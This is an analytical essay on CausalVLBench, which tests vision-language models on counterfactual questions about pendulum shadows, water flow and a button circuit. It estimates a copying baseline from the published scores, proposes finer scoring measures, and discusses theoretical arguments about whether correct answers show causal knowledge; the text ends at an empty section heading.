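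A tester can make the intended reading clear by describing in the prompt how the change comes about. Rubenstein and colleagues treat do-interventions as corresponding to real or hypothetical physical actions. Setting a light bulb to "off" might mean flipping the switch or removing the bulb. For the pendulum, the tester could write that somebody lengthens the shadow by painting over the ground, without touching the light or the pendulum. For the green light in Causal Circuit, the tester could write that somebody removes the bulb while the arm is still pressing the button. A tester who wants backtracking could ask which positions of the light and pendulum might have produced the longer shadow, and accept more than one answer.

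### Conditions for a single right answer

A counterfactual question of this kind has one right answer if it meets four conditions:

- Every exact setting that fits the new value leads to the same categories for the other variables, or the question states the exact setting.
- The image and the stated values reveal enough about the background variables to fix the result.
- The wording makes clear whether the causes of the changed variable stay as they were.
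- The written rules agree with the equations, and the prompt lists the possible values of every variable.

A tester can check the first two conditions with a program. It would run the simulator on every exact setting that fits the question and every background value that fits the image and the stated values, then check whether the resulting categories always agree. With the pendulum at 0, a question that moves the light to the center passes, but one that moves it to the right fails. A question that fails can stay in the test if the answer key lists every result the simulator can produce as correct. For the light on the right, the key would list three of the nine combinations of shadow length and shadow position.

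## Scoring, and what a model earns by copying the given state

Komanduri and colleagues score a reply by the share of its values that match the answer key, so a reply with three of the four values right earns 75 percent. The main score is the average over all questions about a scene. The table lists this average for all nine models, both with no solved examples and with eight.

| Model | Pendulum | Water Flow | Causal Circuit |
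|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 84.1 → 83.5 | 83.4 → 85.0 | 94.9 → 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.8 → 87.4 | 79.9 → 86.7 | 99.1 → 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.4 → 86.5 | 80.3 → 88.3 | 97.0 → 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27B (four examples) | 61.1 → 83.7 | 83.0 → 83.2 | 94.2 → 94.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-9B | 80.1 → 73.4 | 83.4 → 81.2 | 74.4 → 94.9 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 38.8 → 80.3 | 71.0 → 84.1 | 58.1 → 96.8 |
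| OpenFlamingo-9B | 22.4 → 81.7 | 33.0 → 83.9 | 3.9 → 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 77.9 → 0.0 | 51.4 → 0.0 | 41.6 → 0.0 |
| Otter-9B | 22.6 → 0.4 | 34.0 → 6.2 | 43.8 → 6.3 |

These models were current or already dated in 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Most of the scores look good. On the pendulum, seven of the nine models reach at least 80 percent with at least one number of examples, and LLaVA-OneVision, a small model, has the best zero-shot score.

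A program that picked a random category for each pendulum variable would score 33 percent, and one that also copied the new value from the question would score 50. Scores near zero therefore suggest replies that are off topic or in the wrong form, rather than mistakes about physics. Long prompts may be part of the reason, since Otter trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens (the word pieces a model processes). But OpenFlamingo has the same limit and improves greatly with examples.

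### The copying baseline

Komanduri and colleagues warn that a model can inflate its average by "simply predicting the initial input states". They call the results in their main table "seemingly favorable" for this reason, but they don't calculate what copying alone would score. Their breakdown by intervened variable makes an estimate possible.

Consider a program that ignores both the image and the causal rules. It repeats the four stated values and changes only the one named in the question. Its score is the copying baseline. (If it failed to change even the named value, it would lose another 25 points.)

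On questions about shadow length or shadow position, this program is always right, because neither variable has descendants. On questions about the pendulum or the light, it gets those two variables right and is right about the shadow only when the shadow's category happens to stay the same. In general, for n variables of which k are descendants, the baseline is

```
baseline = 1 − (k/n) × (1 − s)
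```

where s is the share of descendant values that stay in the same category. The baseline rises as the graph grows. If 70 percent of the descendant values change, copying earns 65 percent when two of four variables are descendants, but 86 percent when two of ten are.

Several models produce nearly the same set of scores on the four pendulum interventions:

| Model and number of examples | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
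|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27B, 2 | 71.8 | 64.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27B, 4 | 72.0 | 65.0 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenFlamingo, 2 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 99.9 | 96.0 |

These models have different makers and underlying language models, so they are unlikely to share the same partial knowledge of shadows. Copying is a simpler explanation. Any model that copies would get perfect scores on the two shadow questions and a fixed score on each of the others. If this explanation is right, the copying baseline is about 71 for the angle, 65 for the light, and 84 for the pendulum scene as a whole.

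This is an inference from the published tables, and Komanduri and colleagues do not report such a baseline. Averages can't show which values a model repeated in a particular reply. The models could also share a systematic error that happens to earn the same scores.

The printed equations allow a partial check. If, as before, the categories divide each range into equal thirds and the simulator picks settings evenly across each range, copying would score roughly 75 percent when the pendulum moves and 71 percent when the light does. The order matches the table, but both figures are four to six points higher than the scores there, so the real category boundaries may be different, perhaps chosen to put similar numbers of images in each category. If the higher figures were correct, the baseline for the whole scene would be about 86 or 87, and even the best pendulum scores would barely match it.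 Komanduri and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone could check the baseline by running the copying rule on the answer key.

Many of the headline scores look less impressive against a baseline of 84. LLaVA-OneVision stays within about a point of it no matter how many examples it is given. Qwen2.5-VL's 87.4, the best pendulum score, is only about a fifth of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, and Gemini's 86.5 is about a sixth of the way.

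In Water Flow, the copying baseline is probably about 83. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen-VL-Chat both score 83.4 without examples, and DeepSeek-VL2-27B scores between 83.0 and 83.2 with zero, two or four examples. Gemini's 88.3 with eight examples is the clearest improvement over that baseline.

### Accuracy on the descendants alone

On questions about the pendulum or the light, two of the four values should be easy, because the question supplies one and the rules say that the other stays the same. Let a be the average score on these questions, u the accuracy on the two easy values and d the accuracy on the two descendants. Each pair makes up half of the score, so

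```
a = (u + d) / 2
d = 2a − u
```

If the model always gets the easy values right, u is 1 and descendant accuracy is 2a − 1, so a score of 65 percent means that only 30 percent of the shadow values are right. This assumes that the breakdown gives equal credit for each of the four values, as the headline score does. If the model sometimes gets an easy value wrong, its descendant accuracy is higher, so 2a − 1 is a lower bound. For example, Qwen2.5-VL's best score on the light is 76.9 percent, which implies a descendant accuracy of 54 percent if the easy values are always right and 59 percent if they are right 95 percent of the time.

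The assumption is reasonable for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini with eight examples. Both score 100 percent on the two shadow questions, so they can produce the required format and keep the pendulum and light unchanged when they should. The assumption is less reasonable for Gemini without examples, which scores 92.5 percent on questions about shadow position.

The table compares the resulting estimates with three simple rules.

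| Rule or model | Pendulum moves | Light moves |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the shadow's old values | 43 | 30 |
| Guessing among all three values | 33 | 33 |
| Guessing between the two new values | 28.5 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no examples | 29 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, eight examples | 48 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no examples | 39 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight examples | 43 | 52 |

Copying does worse than blind guessing when the light moves, because the shadow usually changes category. Models that appear to copy still score 65 percent on these questions because of the two easy values.

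Without examples, Gemini scores 46 percent on questions about the light, well above all three simple rules, so it probably has some useful knowledge of how light affects a shadow. This isn't visible in the headline scores, because Gemini's zero-shot average is slightly lower than LLaVA-OneVision's. But when the pendulum moves, Gemini is no better than copying even with eight examples, and Qwen2.5-VL is only about five points better. Almost all of the two models' advantage over copying comes from questions about the light.

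Komanduri and colleagues also average the accuracy on downstream variables, which they show in a plot, not a table. They say most models perform poorly, "often obtaining around 50%-60% in accuracy", and find that most improve with more examples. On their poster, they summarize the problem as difficulty carrying causal effects through to descendants.

A score of 54 percent should be compared with a maximum below 100 percent, because the broad categories leave some questions with several possible answers. For example, when the light moves from center to right over a vertical pendulum, a model that always gave the most likely category for each shadow value would score a little over 70 percent, again assuming equal thirds.

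### When trying costs points

In Water Flow, a model can lose points by attempting the causal inference. When the question changes the ball's size, Qwen2.5-VL scores 61.5 without examples and Gemini scores 67.6. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen-VL-Chat, whose scores are close to what copying would earn, get 79.5 and 80.2.

Ball size has two descendants, water level and water flow, so the same formula applies. It gives descendant accuracies of about 23 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 35 percent for Gemini, compared with roughly 60 percent for the two models that appear to copy the given state.

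The likely reason is the misleading rule that a change in ball size changes the water level. With equal categories, the level would stay the same in about 58 percent of cases, averaged over all changes of ball size. If the flow's category is about as stable, copying would score close to 80 percent, which is consistent with the scores of the models that appear to copy. A model that always changed both values, and picked at random between the remaining categories, would get only about 20 percent of the values right, which is close to Qwen2.5-VL's 23 percent.

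Confusion over the category names is a less likely explanation. One printed version of the prompt lists low, medium and high as the water levels, although another omits them. Such confusion should also lower scores on the other Water Flow questions. But if the three interventions are about equally common, Qwen2.5-VL's overall average of 79.9 implies a score of about 89 on questions about hole position and water level, where LLaVA-OneVision scored 85.9 and 85.0. Those two variables each have only one descendant, the flow, so a score of 89 means that about 56 percent of the flow values are right, compared with 40 to 44 percent for LLaVA-OneVision.

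So Qwen2.5-VL seems better than LLaVA-OneVision at predicting the direct effects on the flow and worse at predicting the effects of the ball. Its headline score in Water Flow is still 3.5 points lower, so a developer choosing between the two by that score would pick LLaVA-OneVision, which appears to copy the given state.

With solved examples, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini overtake the copying baseline in Water Flow. The examples show how often the water level stays in the same category, which the written rules do not. A model could use this to correct its estimate of how much a ball raises the water, or it could just learn to repeat "medium" more often. Either change would raise the average score.

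### Causal Circuit is different

Copying can't explain the high scores in Causal Circuit. If the arm moves from the green button to the blue one, the green light goes off and the blue light comes on, while the red light stays on because either of the other two can activate it. A reply that copies the old lights gets only the arm and the red light right, so it scores 50 percent.

Under the written rules, every move of the arm changes at least one light, so copying scores at most 75 percent on these questions. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini both average at least 89 percent on each of the four interventions, at every number of examples. If they always get the arm right, at least 86 percent of their answers about the lights after the arm moves are correct. This assumes that the answer key follows the written rules.

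DeepSeek-VL2-27B appears to copy the given values in the pendulum scene, but it scores above 81 percent on every Causal Circuit intervention with up to four examples. The same model can therefore update values in one scene and repeat them in another, probably because the Causal Circuit rules largely state the answer and the pendulum rules do not.

### Scores for newer models

Komanduri and colleagues did not test OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, citing limited resources, and encouraged others to test them. Later scores on the counterfactual task are scarce. BridgeVLM, a specially trained model introduced by Yu, Li and Ma (2026) in *From Prompts to Tokens*, is listed with a score of 87.7, without the scene or the number of solved examples. The score is hard to interpret without those details, because it would be about four points above the score for copying the given state in the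 pendulum scene, but below most models' scores in Causal Circuit.

CCRV-Bench provides more recent results on a related task. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with and without constraints meant to remove shortcuts, such as replacing object names with symbols. Of the benchmark's four causal tasks, the constraints reduced average performance most on predicting the outcome of an intervention. This suggests that shortcuts still matter for newer models, but it doesn't show how often those models would copy the factual state in CausalVLBench.

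### Measures that separate the errors

A better set of scores would distinguish copying from other mistakes. For example, the scene with a vertical pendulum, an overhead light and a short shadow at center could be paired with a question in which the light moves to exactly 60. With equal categories again, the correct answer is a pendulum at center, a light on the right, and a medium shadow on the left. The table scores that answer and three wrong ones.

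| Reply | Average | Descendant accuracy | All four right | Missed changes | Spurious changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | Yes | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Shadow stays short and at center | 50 | 0 | No | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Shadow is medium but on the right | 75 | 50 | No | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Shadow is correct but the pendulum moves left | 75 | 100 | No | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

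The last two replies have the same average but contain different errors. One puts the shadow on the wrong side, while the other gets the optics right but wrongly has the light move the pendulum.

Descendant accuracy gives no credit for easy values, so copying scores zero on this question. But it does not penalize a model for moving the pendulum. Copying can also score above zero when descendants often keep their categories, as with the 60 percent on ball size. A stricter version would count only descendants whose category changes, so copying would always score zero.

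Counting a reply as correct only if all four values are right catches any error, including a moved pendulum. A model that got the two easy values right and guessed the other two would succeed one time in nine. But a reply with three correct values scores the same as one with none, so this score works best alongside one that gives partial credit.

Separate rates for missed and spurious changes show what kind of mistake a model makes. A missed change is a value that the model should have changed but didn't, and a spurious change is a value that it changed but shouldn't have. A model that copies the given state misses every change and makes no spurious ones. A model that backtracks from shadow to light makes spurious changes to the light's position. These rates would also test the explanation given above for the ball-size questions. If Qwen2.5-VL takes the rule too literally, most of its errors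 on them should be spurious changes in water level and flow. A third rate, for values that the model rightly changes but to the wrong category, would count errors such as placing the shadow on the wrong side.

### Checking whether answers agree with each other

All of these measures need an answer key. Other checks compare a model's answers to related questions with one another, and they work even for photographs, which are not generated from equations. In 1998, David Galles and Judea Pearl set out three properties that counterfactuals in a structural causal model must have. The examples use the earlier scene, with the pendulum at 0, the light at 100 and a shadow 3 long, centred at 10.

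- **Effectiveness:** after do(X = x), the value of X is x. If the question moves the light to 60, the answer must put the light at 60. A model that repeats the whole factual state fails this check.
- **Composition:** if do(X = x) would make W equal w, then also setting W to w changes nothing else. Moving the light to 60 makes the shadow 6.9 long and centres it at 5.5. If somebody moved the light to 60 and also painted the shadow to be exactly 6.9 long, its centre would still have to be at 5.5. Similarly, setting the light to 100, where it already is, must leave the whole scene unchanged.
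- **Reversibility:** if do(X = x, W = w) makes Y equal y, and do(X = x, Y = y) makes W equal w, then do(X = x) alone makes Y equal y. Suppose a model puts the shadow's centre at 5.5 when the light is set to 60 and the length to 6.9. It also gives a length of 6.9 when the light is set to 60 and the centre to 5.5. It must then put the centre at 5.5 when the question sets only the light. Answering 10 would contradict its other two answers.

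Reversibility matters most for systems with feedback, where two variables can affect each other and the equations may have several solutions. In graphs without loops, such as the three in CausalVLBench, reversibility follows from composition. Testing for it can still expose contradictions in a language model's answers, because those answers may not all come from a single causal model.

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* evaluates programs that draw the counterfactual picture instead of describing it. It scores them on composition, effectiveness, the realism of their pictures, and whether they keep changes to a minimum.

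A model can pass all three checks and still give wrong answers. The copying rule passes them because it sets the named variable correctly and leaves everything else alone. Its answers are consistent with a causal graph that has no arrows, where moving a lamp does not affect a shadow. A tester therefore also needs to measure descendant accuracy, or at least include some questions for which a change is certain.

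Broad categories can also make a perfect model appear inconsistent. Suppose a larger ball would raise the water to the lower end of "medium". A second question uses the larger ball and also sets the water level to "medium", which could mean the upper end. The jet might land in a different category even though the model has made no mistake. A fair composition check in Water Flow would have to include the exact level in the second question.

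## From right answers to a model of the mechanism

Komanduri and colleagues present counterfactual prediction as a test of whether vision-language models can infer causal mechanisms. A high score is not conclusive, because a model can reach right answers in several ways, and people mean different things by "having" a mechanism.

### What it could mean to model a mechanism

In the weakest sense, a model has the mechanism for shadow length if it predicts the length correctly over a stated range of interventions, however it does so. This idea owes much to the philosopher James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) treats an explanation as something that lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward requires a causal generalization to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions, and the range can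 be wide or narrow. With a vertical pendulum, for example, moving the light further from overhead lengthens the shadow only once the light is about 20 units away. So anyone who claims that a model knows how light affects shadows should say which settings the test covered.

A stronger sense also requires modularity, meaning that the model still answers correctly when one mechanism changes and the others stay the same. In a narrower glass, the same ball would raise the water further, but any given water level would still produce the same jet. A model with separate mechanisms for level and flow would only have to revise how the ball affects the level. A model that had learned a single link from ball size to flow couldn't revise that part separately, and would probably get the jet wrong.

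Every do-intervention is a simple test of modularity, since it replaces one equation with a constant. When CausalVLBench sets the water level directly, the model has to keep the flow equation even though the ball no longer controls the level. But the benchmark never replaces an equation with a different one, as narrowing the glass would.

In the strongest sense, a model represents the mechanism if one of its internal states stands for the light's position, another for the shadow's length, and so on, with the same connections between them as in the scene. Changing the state for the light would then change the model's answer about the shadow but not its answer about the pendulum. (The mechanism here is the scene's, whereas "mechanistic" in "mechanistic interpretability" refers to the workings of the network itself.) A model could have such states and still answer badly, for instance because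 it gets the format of the reply wrong. It could also answer a limited set of questions well without them.

### Other routes to a right answer

Critics often use "pattern matching" to describe at least five different ways of answering without modelling the mechanism, and these lead to different answers on the pendulum task. The example in the table starts with a vertical pendulum, the light overhead and a short shadow at center, and the light is then moved to exactly 60.

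| Route | Predicted shadow | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the factual state | Short, at center | Misses every change in the shadow |
| Following the written rules without knowing magnitudes | Any new length and any new position | Often puts the shadow on the wrong side, and changes values that should stay |
| Recalling familiar physics | Longer, on the left | Fails where a scene departs from everyday physics |
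| Recalling causal statements from text | Longer, perhaps on the left | Fails where no common statement fits the case |
| Interpolating between solved examples | Whatever the most similar example shows | Fails when no example is similar, or when there are none |

The correct answer is a medium shadow on the left, so every route except copying could produce it. A tilted pendulum distinguishes the routes better. Suppose the pendulum hangs at −40, to the left, and the light is overhead, so the shadow is 5.6 long. Moving the light to 60 brings the rays into line with the pendulum, and the shadow shrinks to the minimum of 3. A model that worked out where the rays land would predict a shorter shadow, while a model that relied on the common statement that a low sun casts long shadows would predict a longer one.

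Familiar physics fits awkwardly on this list, because a model that knows how light travels and applies that knowledge to a new scene arguably does have the mechanism, even though it learned it elsewhere. Komanduri and colleagues note that models are more likely to be familiar with systems that follow physical laws. That familiarity is a problem for the test only if the test is meant to show whether a model can learn a mechanism from the scene it is given.

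Solved examples can help more than their small number suggests. Each one describes a factual scene, including the pendulum angle, the light position and the resulting shadow. With three categories for each cause, there are nine combinations. If these are equally common, the chance that at least one of eight examples shows the combination the question leads to is

```
1 − (8/9)^8 ≈ 0.61
```

In most eight-example prompts, then, a model could find an example with the matching pendulum and light and copy its shadow. Qwen2.5-VL's estimated accuracy at predicting the shadow after the light moves rises from 30 percent without examples to 54 percent with eight. The model may have improved by working out how far shadows stretch or by copying the closest example.

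Interpolation between examples cannot explain zero-shot results, because the model is given no examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash still predicts the shadow after the light moves more accurately than copying or rule-following with random magnitudes would, so the likely sources of its predictions are physics and remembered statements.

Two models with similar scores may also reach their answers in different ways. In CCRV-Bench, Gao and colleagues found that Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 89.8 percent on plain causal questions and GPT-5.5 scored 89.3 percent. Under the constraints meant to remove shortcuts, Gemini lost 29.7 points and GPT-5.5 lost 10.4, a difference the plain scores did not reveal. Some of that loss may be unrelated to causation, because one constraint requires the model to give an object's coordinates.

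### The argument from the causal hierarchy

There is a more theoretical argument for reading right answers as evidence of causal knowledge:

1. Associations do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions.
2. The model answers counterfactual questions correctly.
3. Therefore, the model has more than associations.

The claim about correct answers is only partly true of the models in CausalVLBench. It holds fairly well for Causal Circuit, but in the pendulum scene even the best models get only about half of the changed shadow values right. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, gives mathematical support to the claim about associations.

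The theorem considers all the structural causal models that could govern a given set of observed variables. For one such model M, a higher level j of the hierarchy "collapses" to a lower level i if every model that matches M on all level-i probabilities also matches it on all level-j probabilities. In that case, M's level-i probabilities determine its level-j probabilities.

Bareinboim and colleagues group together the models that agree on every counterfactual and represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. They prove that the points where any collapse occurs have measure zero, which means that a model picked at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of collapsing. *Neural Causal Abstractions* extends this to coarse models of detailed systems, so grouping values into broad categories doesn't generally avoid the result.

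A claim about "almost all" systems can still have infinitely many exceptions, just as a line takes up no area in a square but contains infinitely many points. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that, without further assumptions, observations never settle all the effects of interventions. The effects of interventions do settle all the counterfactuals in some exceptional systems, including systems in which the causes fully determine their effects.

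The pendulum scene is one of these exceptions. Its angle and light vary at random, but together they determine the shadow exactly. Anyone who knew the result of every intervention on these two causes could answer every counterfactual question about exact values, because the factual state gives the pendulum angle and there is no hidden influence to infer.

### What the graph in the prompt adds

Observations alone can't determine what happens when somebody moves the light, but the prompt also gives the model the causal rules. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under their theorem, because observations combined with a causal graph are often enough. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* provides algorithms for determining when they are enough, both for the effects of interventions and for counterfactuals.

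In the pendulum scene, the calculation is easy. The simulator chooses the angle and the light independently, and nothing else affects the shadow. To find out what the shadow would have been with the light at 60, a system could search its memory for another picture with the same pendulum angle and the light at 60, and read off the shadow. The rules tell it to hold the pendulum still. The rest is association:

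```
P(shadow | do(light = 60), angle = 0) = P(shadow | light = 60, angle = 0)
```

A model could therefore answer every well-posed pendulum question correctly by combining learned associations with the written rules. It would then have "more than associations", but the extra knowledge could have come from the prompt.

Water Flow is harder to explain away, because the amount of water in the glass, h, is a background variable. In an ordinary version of the system, the usual equation holds and h stays the same when somebody changes the ball. In a strange hypothetical version, this is true for small balls, but for large balls the equation uses 4.9 − h in place of h. Since h is uniformly distributed between 1.0 and 3.9, so is 4.9 − h.

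| Water in the glass | Level with the smallest ball | Level with the largest ball, ordinary version | Level with the largest ball, strange version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.5 |

An experimenter who put one ball in each of a million glasses would see the same spread of levels in both versions. But the versions differ in what would have happened in a particular glass with a different ball. The experimenter could distinguish them by changing the ball in the same glass, but only by assuming that nothing else about the glass had changed in between.

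People reject the strange version because they know that swapping a ball doesn't add or remove water. Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to justify all counterfactual inferences can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments of this kind. A model that reliably gets Water Flow right must therefore have some such assumption, either built in or learned. It could be as simple as "the water stays where it is", which is common knowledge and appears in many texts.

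### Causal claims in the training text

The theorem's first level contains observations of the system itself, such as pictures of pendulums and their shadows. Language models also learn from text in which people describe experiments and state causal conclusions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. One of its examples is that air gets colder with altitude, which a scientist can infer from measurements but a language model can read in an encyclopedia.

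Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" SCM, a structural causal model whose observable data contain causal facts about another system. Physics textbooks are an example of such data. The sentence "lowering a lamp lengthens the shadow" is ordinary text, but it states the effect of an intervention. The researchers conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it best served the training objective. On this view, language models are "causal parrots" that recite causal knowledge without being causal themselves.

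Testing the full conjecture would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that they were the best answers by the training objective. Zečević and colleagues consider these two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so their experiments test only whether models answer correctly. They tested models from 2022 and 2023 on questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 answered 45 percent of the questions correctly at first, and all of them when the prompt included worked examples. Another model, Luminous, improved to 75 percent with an example, but always answering yes would have produced the same score.

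Some chains used invented words, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered all of these correctly, and when given worked examples, it also correctly answered every chain that used real or mixed terms. It can't have read that Quabs cause Blaongs, so it can't have been reciting that fact. But the prompt stated each link, so GPT-4 only had to combine them, which is closer to following written rules than to knowing how anything works.

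The parrot argument is also in tension with its own definition of "causal". Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, regardless of the fact's source. Their objection must then be that a model that recites can answer only the questions its texts happen to cover, and tests can check that claim.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that a passive learner can learn from experiments as well as observations, because it can read about experiments that others have run. Internet text includes many descriptions of interventions, their outcomes and the reasons for them, from scientific papers to accounts of fixing software.

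To test how far such learning extends, they trained an agent to imitate an expert who experimented on systems of five variables, A to E, and then used the results to maximize one of them. D never affected E in the training systems, even indirectly, but had the strongest influence on E in the test systems. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and came close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

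They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The task was to discover whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four examples in the prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could still find the right object when the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

These results refute the general claim that passively trained systems can only repeat causal links from their training data. They are less direct evidence about how a vision-language model answers a question about a pendulum, because the agent could intervene and watch the result, whereas a model in CausalVLBench gets one picture of the factual state and cannot experiment. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that the causal systems they studied were small and had no feedback loops.

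### Lookup tables

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the version in which the table imitates Block's aunt Bertha. The machine, now usually called a "Blockhead", would behave like an intelligent speaker without thinking. If such a machine is possible, correct behavior alone can't prove what produced it.

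The usual reply is that the table would be far too large. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites Drew McDermott's 2014 argument that a humanlike Blockhead is logically possible but physically impossible because the number of possible conversations grows so fast. *Understanding AI* still accepts that the thought experiment shows a permanent limit of purely behavioral tests.

The reply about size works poorly for CausalVLBench. The pendulum has four variables with three values each, so there are at most 81 factual states. A question can change any of the four variables to either of its two other values. That gives

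```
81 × 4 × 2 = 648
```

possible questions in words. Each run draws 1,000 test questions, so some of them must repeat the same wording with a different or identical picture. Water Flow allows at most 486 questions and Causal Circuit 192. A table for all three scenes would have 1,326 rows, which is tiny by the standards of a modern model. With more variables, the reply regains its force. Ten variables of this kind would allow about 1.2 million questions, and twenty would allow about 139 billion.

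This doesn't mean that any tested model memorized such a table. A model would have needed access to the answers first, and a prompt contains at most eight of them. But the data are public, so later models may have trained on them.

Given the written rules, a table with only nine rows would also work, with one row for each combination of pendulum and light categories and the most likely shadow in each. The previous shadow wouldn't affect which row applies. Such a table maps direct causes to effects, as a mechanism does, though coarsely. So storing answers in a table doesn't by itself disqualify a model. The 648-row table is a poor model of the mechanism because it stores the answer to every question as a separate fact and would be useless if someone added a second lamp.

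*Representation in large language models* makes a similar point with a multiplication table. A table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot answer 13 × 12. The paper finds it highly implausible that language models always use lookup tables, given how they perform on tests designed with that possibility in mind. But it warns that success on those tests does not necessarily show that a model uses representations. The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the Blockhead as a null hypothesis and concludes that rejecting it requires studying how models learn and what happens inside them.

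### When success does require a causal model

Under certain conditions, good behavior guarantees causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove this for an agent that chooses an action to maximize a payoff, called its utility. The agent sees some features of its environment and is told which intervention has occurred. It must then choose well without further training. Its choices are measured by regret, the difference between its expected payoff and the best one possible.

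The theorem covers "local" interventions, which change a variable's value without reference to the other variables, such as setting the light to 60 or shifting it by 10 units. It also covers mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. For almost all decision tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions, the agent's optimal choices under all these mixtures determine the causal graph and joint probability distribution of all the variables that influence the payoff.

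The proof works by finding mixtures of interventions at which the best choice changes. Suppose an agent bets, with equal stakes, on whether a shadow will be long or short. One intervention always makes it short, and another makes it long with an unknown probability q. The tester uses the second intervention with probability p and the first otherwise, so the chance of a long shadow is p × q. The agent should switch its bet when this chance passes one half. If it switches at p = 0.625, the tester can infer from its choices alone that q is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. Richens and Everitt extend this idea to entire causal graphs, including variables the agent cannot see.

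An agent that chooses imperfectly but with small regret still makes choices that determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, so weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose well.

The two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. "Almost all" again excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome but not its average.

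Counterfactual prediction meets both assumptions easily. Predicting a shadow doesn't move it, and the best prediction depends on the scene. The difficulty lies in the other conditions:

- **Range:** the theorem requires good choices under every mixture of local interventions on all the environment's variables. CausalVLBench changes one variable at a time to one of a few named values.
- **Accuracy:** the guarantee is strong only when regret is small. A model that gets half of the changed shadow values wrong is far from that.
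- **Source of the knowledge:** even if a tester could recover the causal graph from a model's answers, it might just be the graph from the prompt.

The theorem also recovers only the facts about interventions, not counterfactuals. This makes no difference for the pendulum, because the facts about interventions determine its counterfactuals. But in Water Flow, an agent could choose perfectly under every intervention, and its choices still wouldn't show whether the ordinary or the strange version was true.

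A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), suggests that different abilities may require different amounts of causal knowledge, which would give agents a hierarchy similar to Pearl's. It proves, for instance, that an agent that optimizes only for immediate results need not learn how its actions change the state of the world. By the same reasoning, four-variable scenes might require very little causal knowledge, and a wider range of changes would require more. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

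### What wrong answers show

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the way it shows on a particular occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a well-prepared student who fails out of anxiety. It argues that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely to explain away success.

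Some failures in CausalVLBench clearly concern performance rather than knowledge. DeepSeek-VL2-Small's pendulum score falls from 77.9 percent to zero when the prompt includes four solved examples, which can't have erased any knowledge of shadows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output restrictions among the factors that can hide an ability. It also notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models take the same test without them.

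Researchers can sometimes measure a model's probabilities instead of relying on its written reply. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities a model assigns to different texts as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. For the pendulum, a tester could compare the probabilities of "the shadow would be medium" and "the shadow would be short". Companies don't always provide access to these probabilities. A model might also assign a higher probability to the right sentence because it is more common in text, so the method avoids problems of format but doesn't rule out the other ways of reaching a right answer.

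The distinction between competence and performance shouldn't excuse every failure. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many cognitive scientists doubt the two are sharply separate even in people. Anyone who claims that a model has hidden competence needs to specify a condition under which it would appear.

LLaVA-OneVision, like DeepSeek-VL2-27B, appears to copy values in the pendulum scene. But it updates them in Causal Circuit, where it scores 87 percent without examples when the robot arm moves. Since it can output changed values, its pendulum failures more likely come from not representing, or not using, the way light moves a shadow.

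## Whether answers depend on the image and the graph

A tester can learn more about where a model's answers come from by removing part of the prompt. If the model gives the same answer without the picture or the causal rules, it did not need them for that answer. A tester can also change the evidence, for instance by substituting a picture of another scene, and check whether the answer changes too.

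Removing the image or the graph and checking whether the answers change is an imperfect test of whether a model uses them. If a prompt contains the same information twice, removing one copy may change nothing even if the model had used it. A changed answer shows that the input mattered, but not that the model used it well, because an unusual prompt can itself cause errors. An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change, if gains and losses cancel out.

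### Without the causal rules

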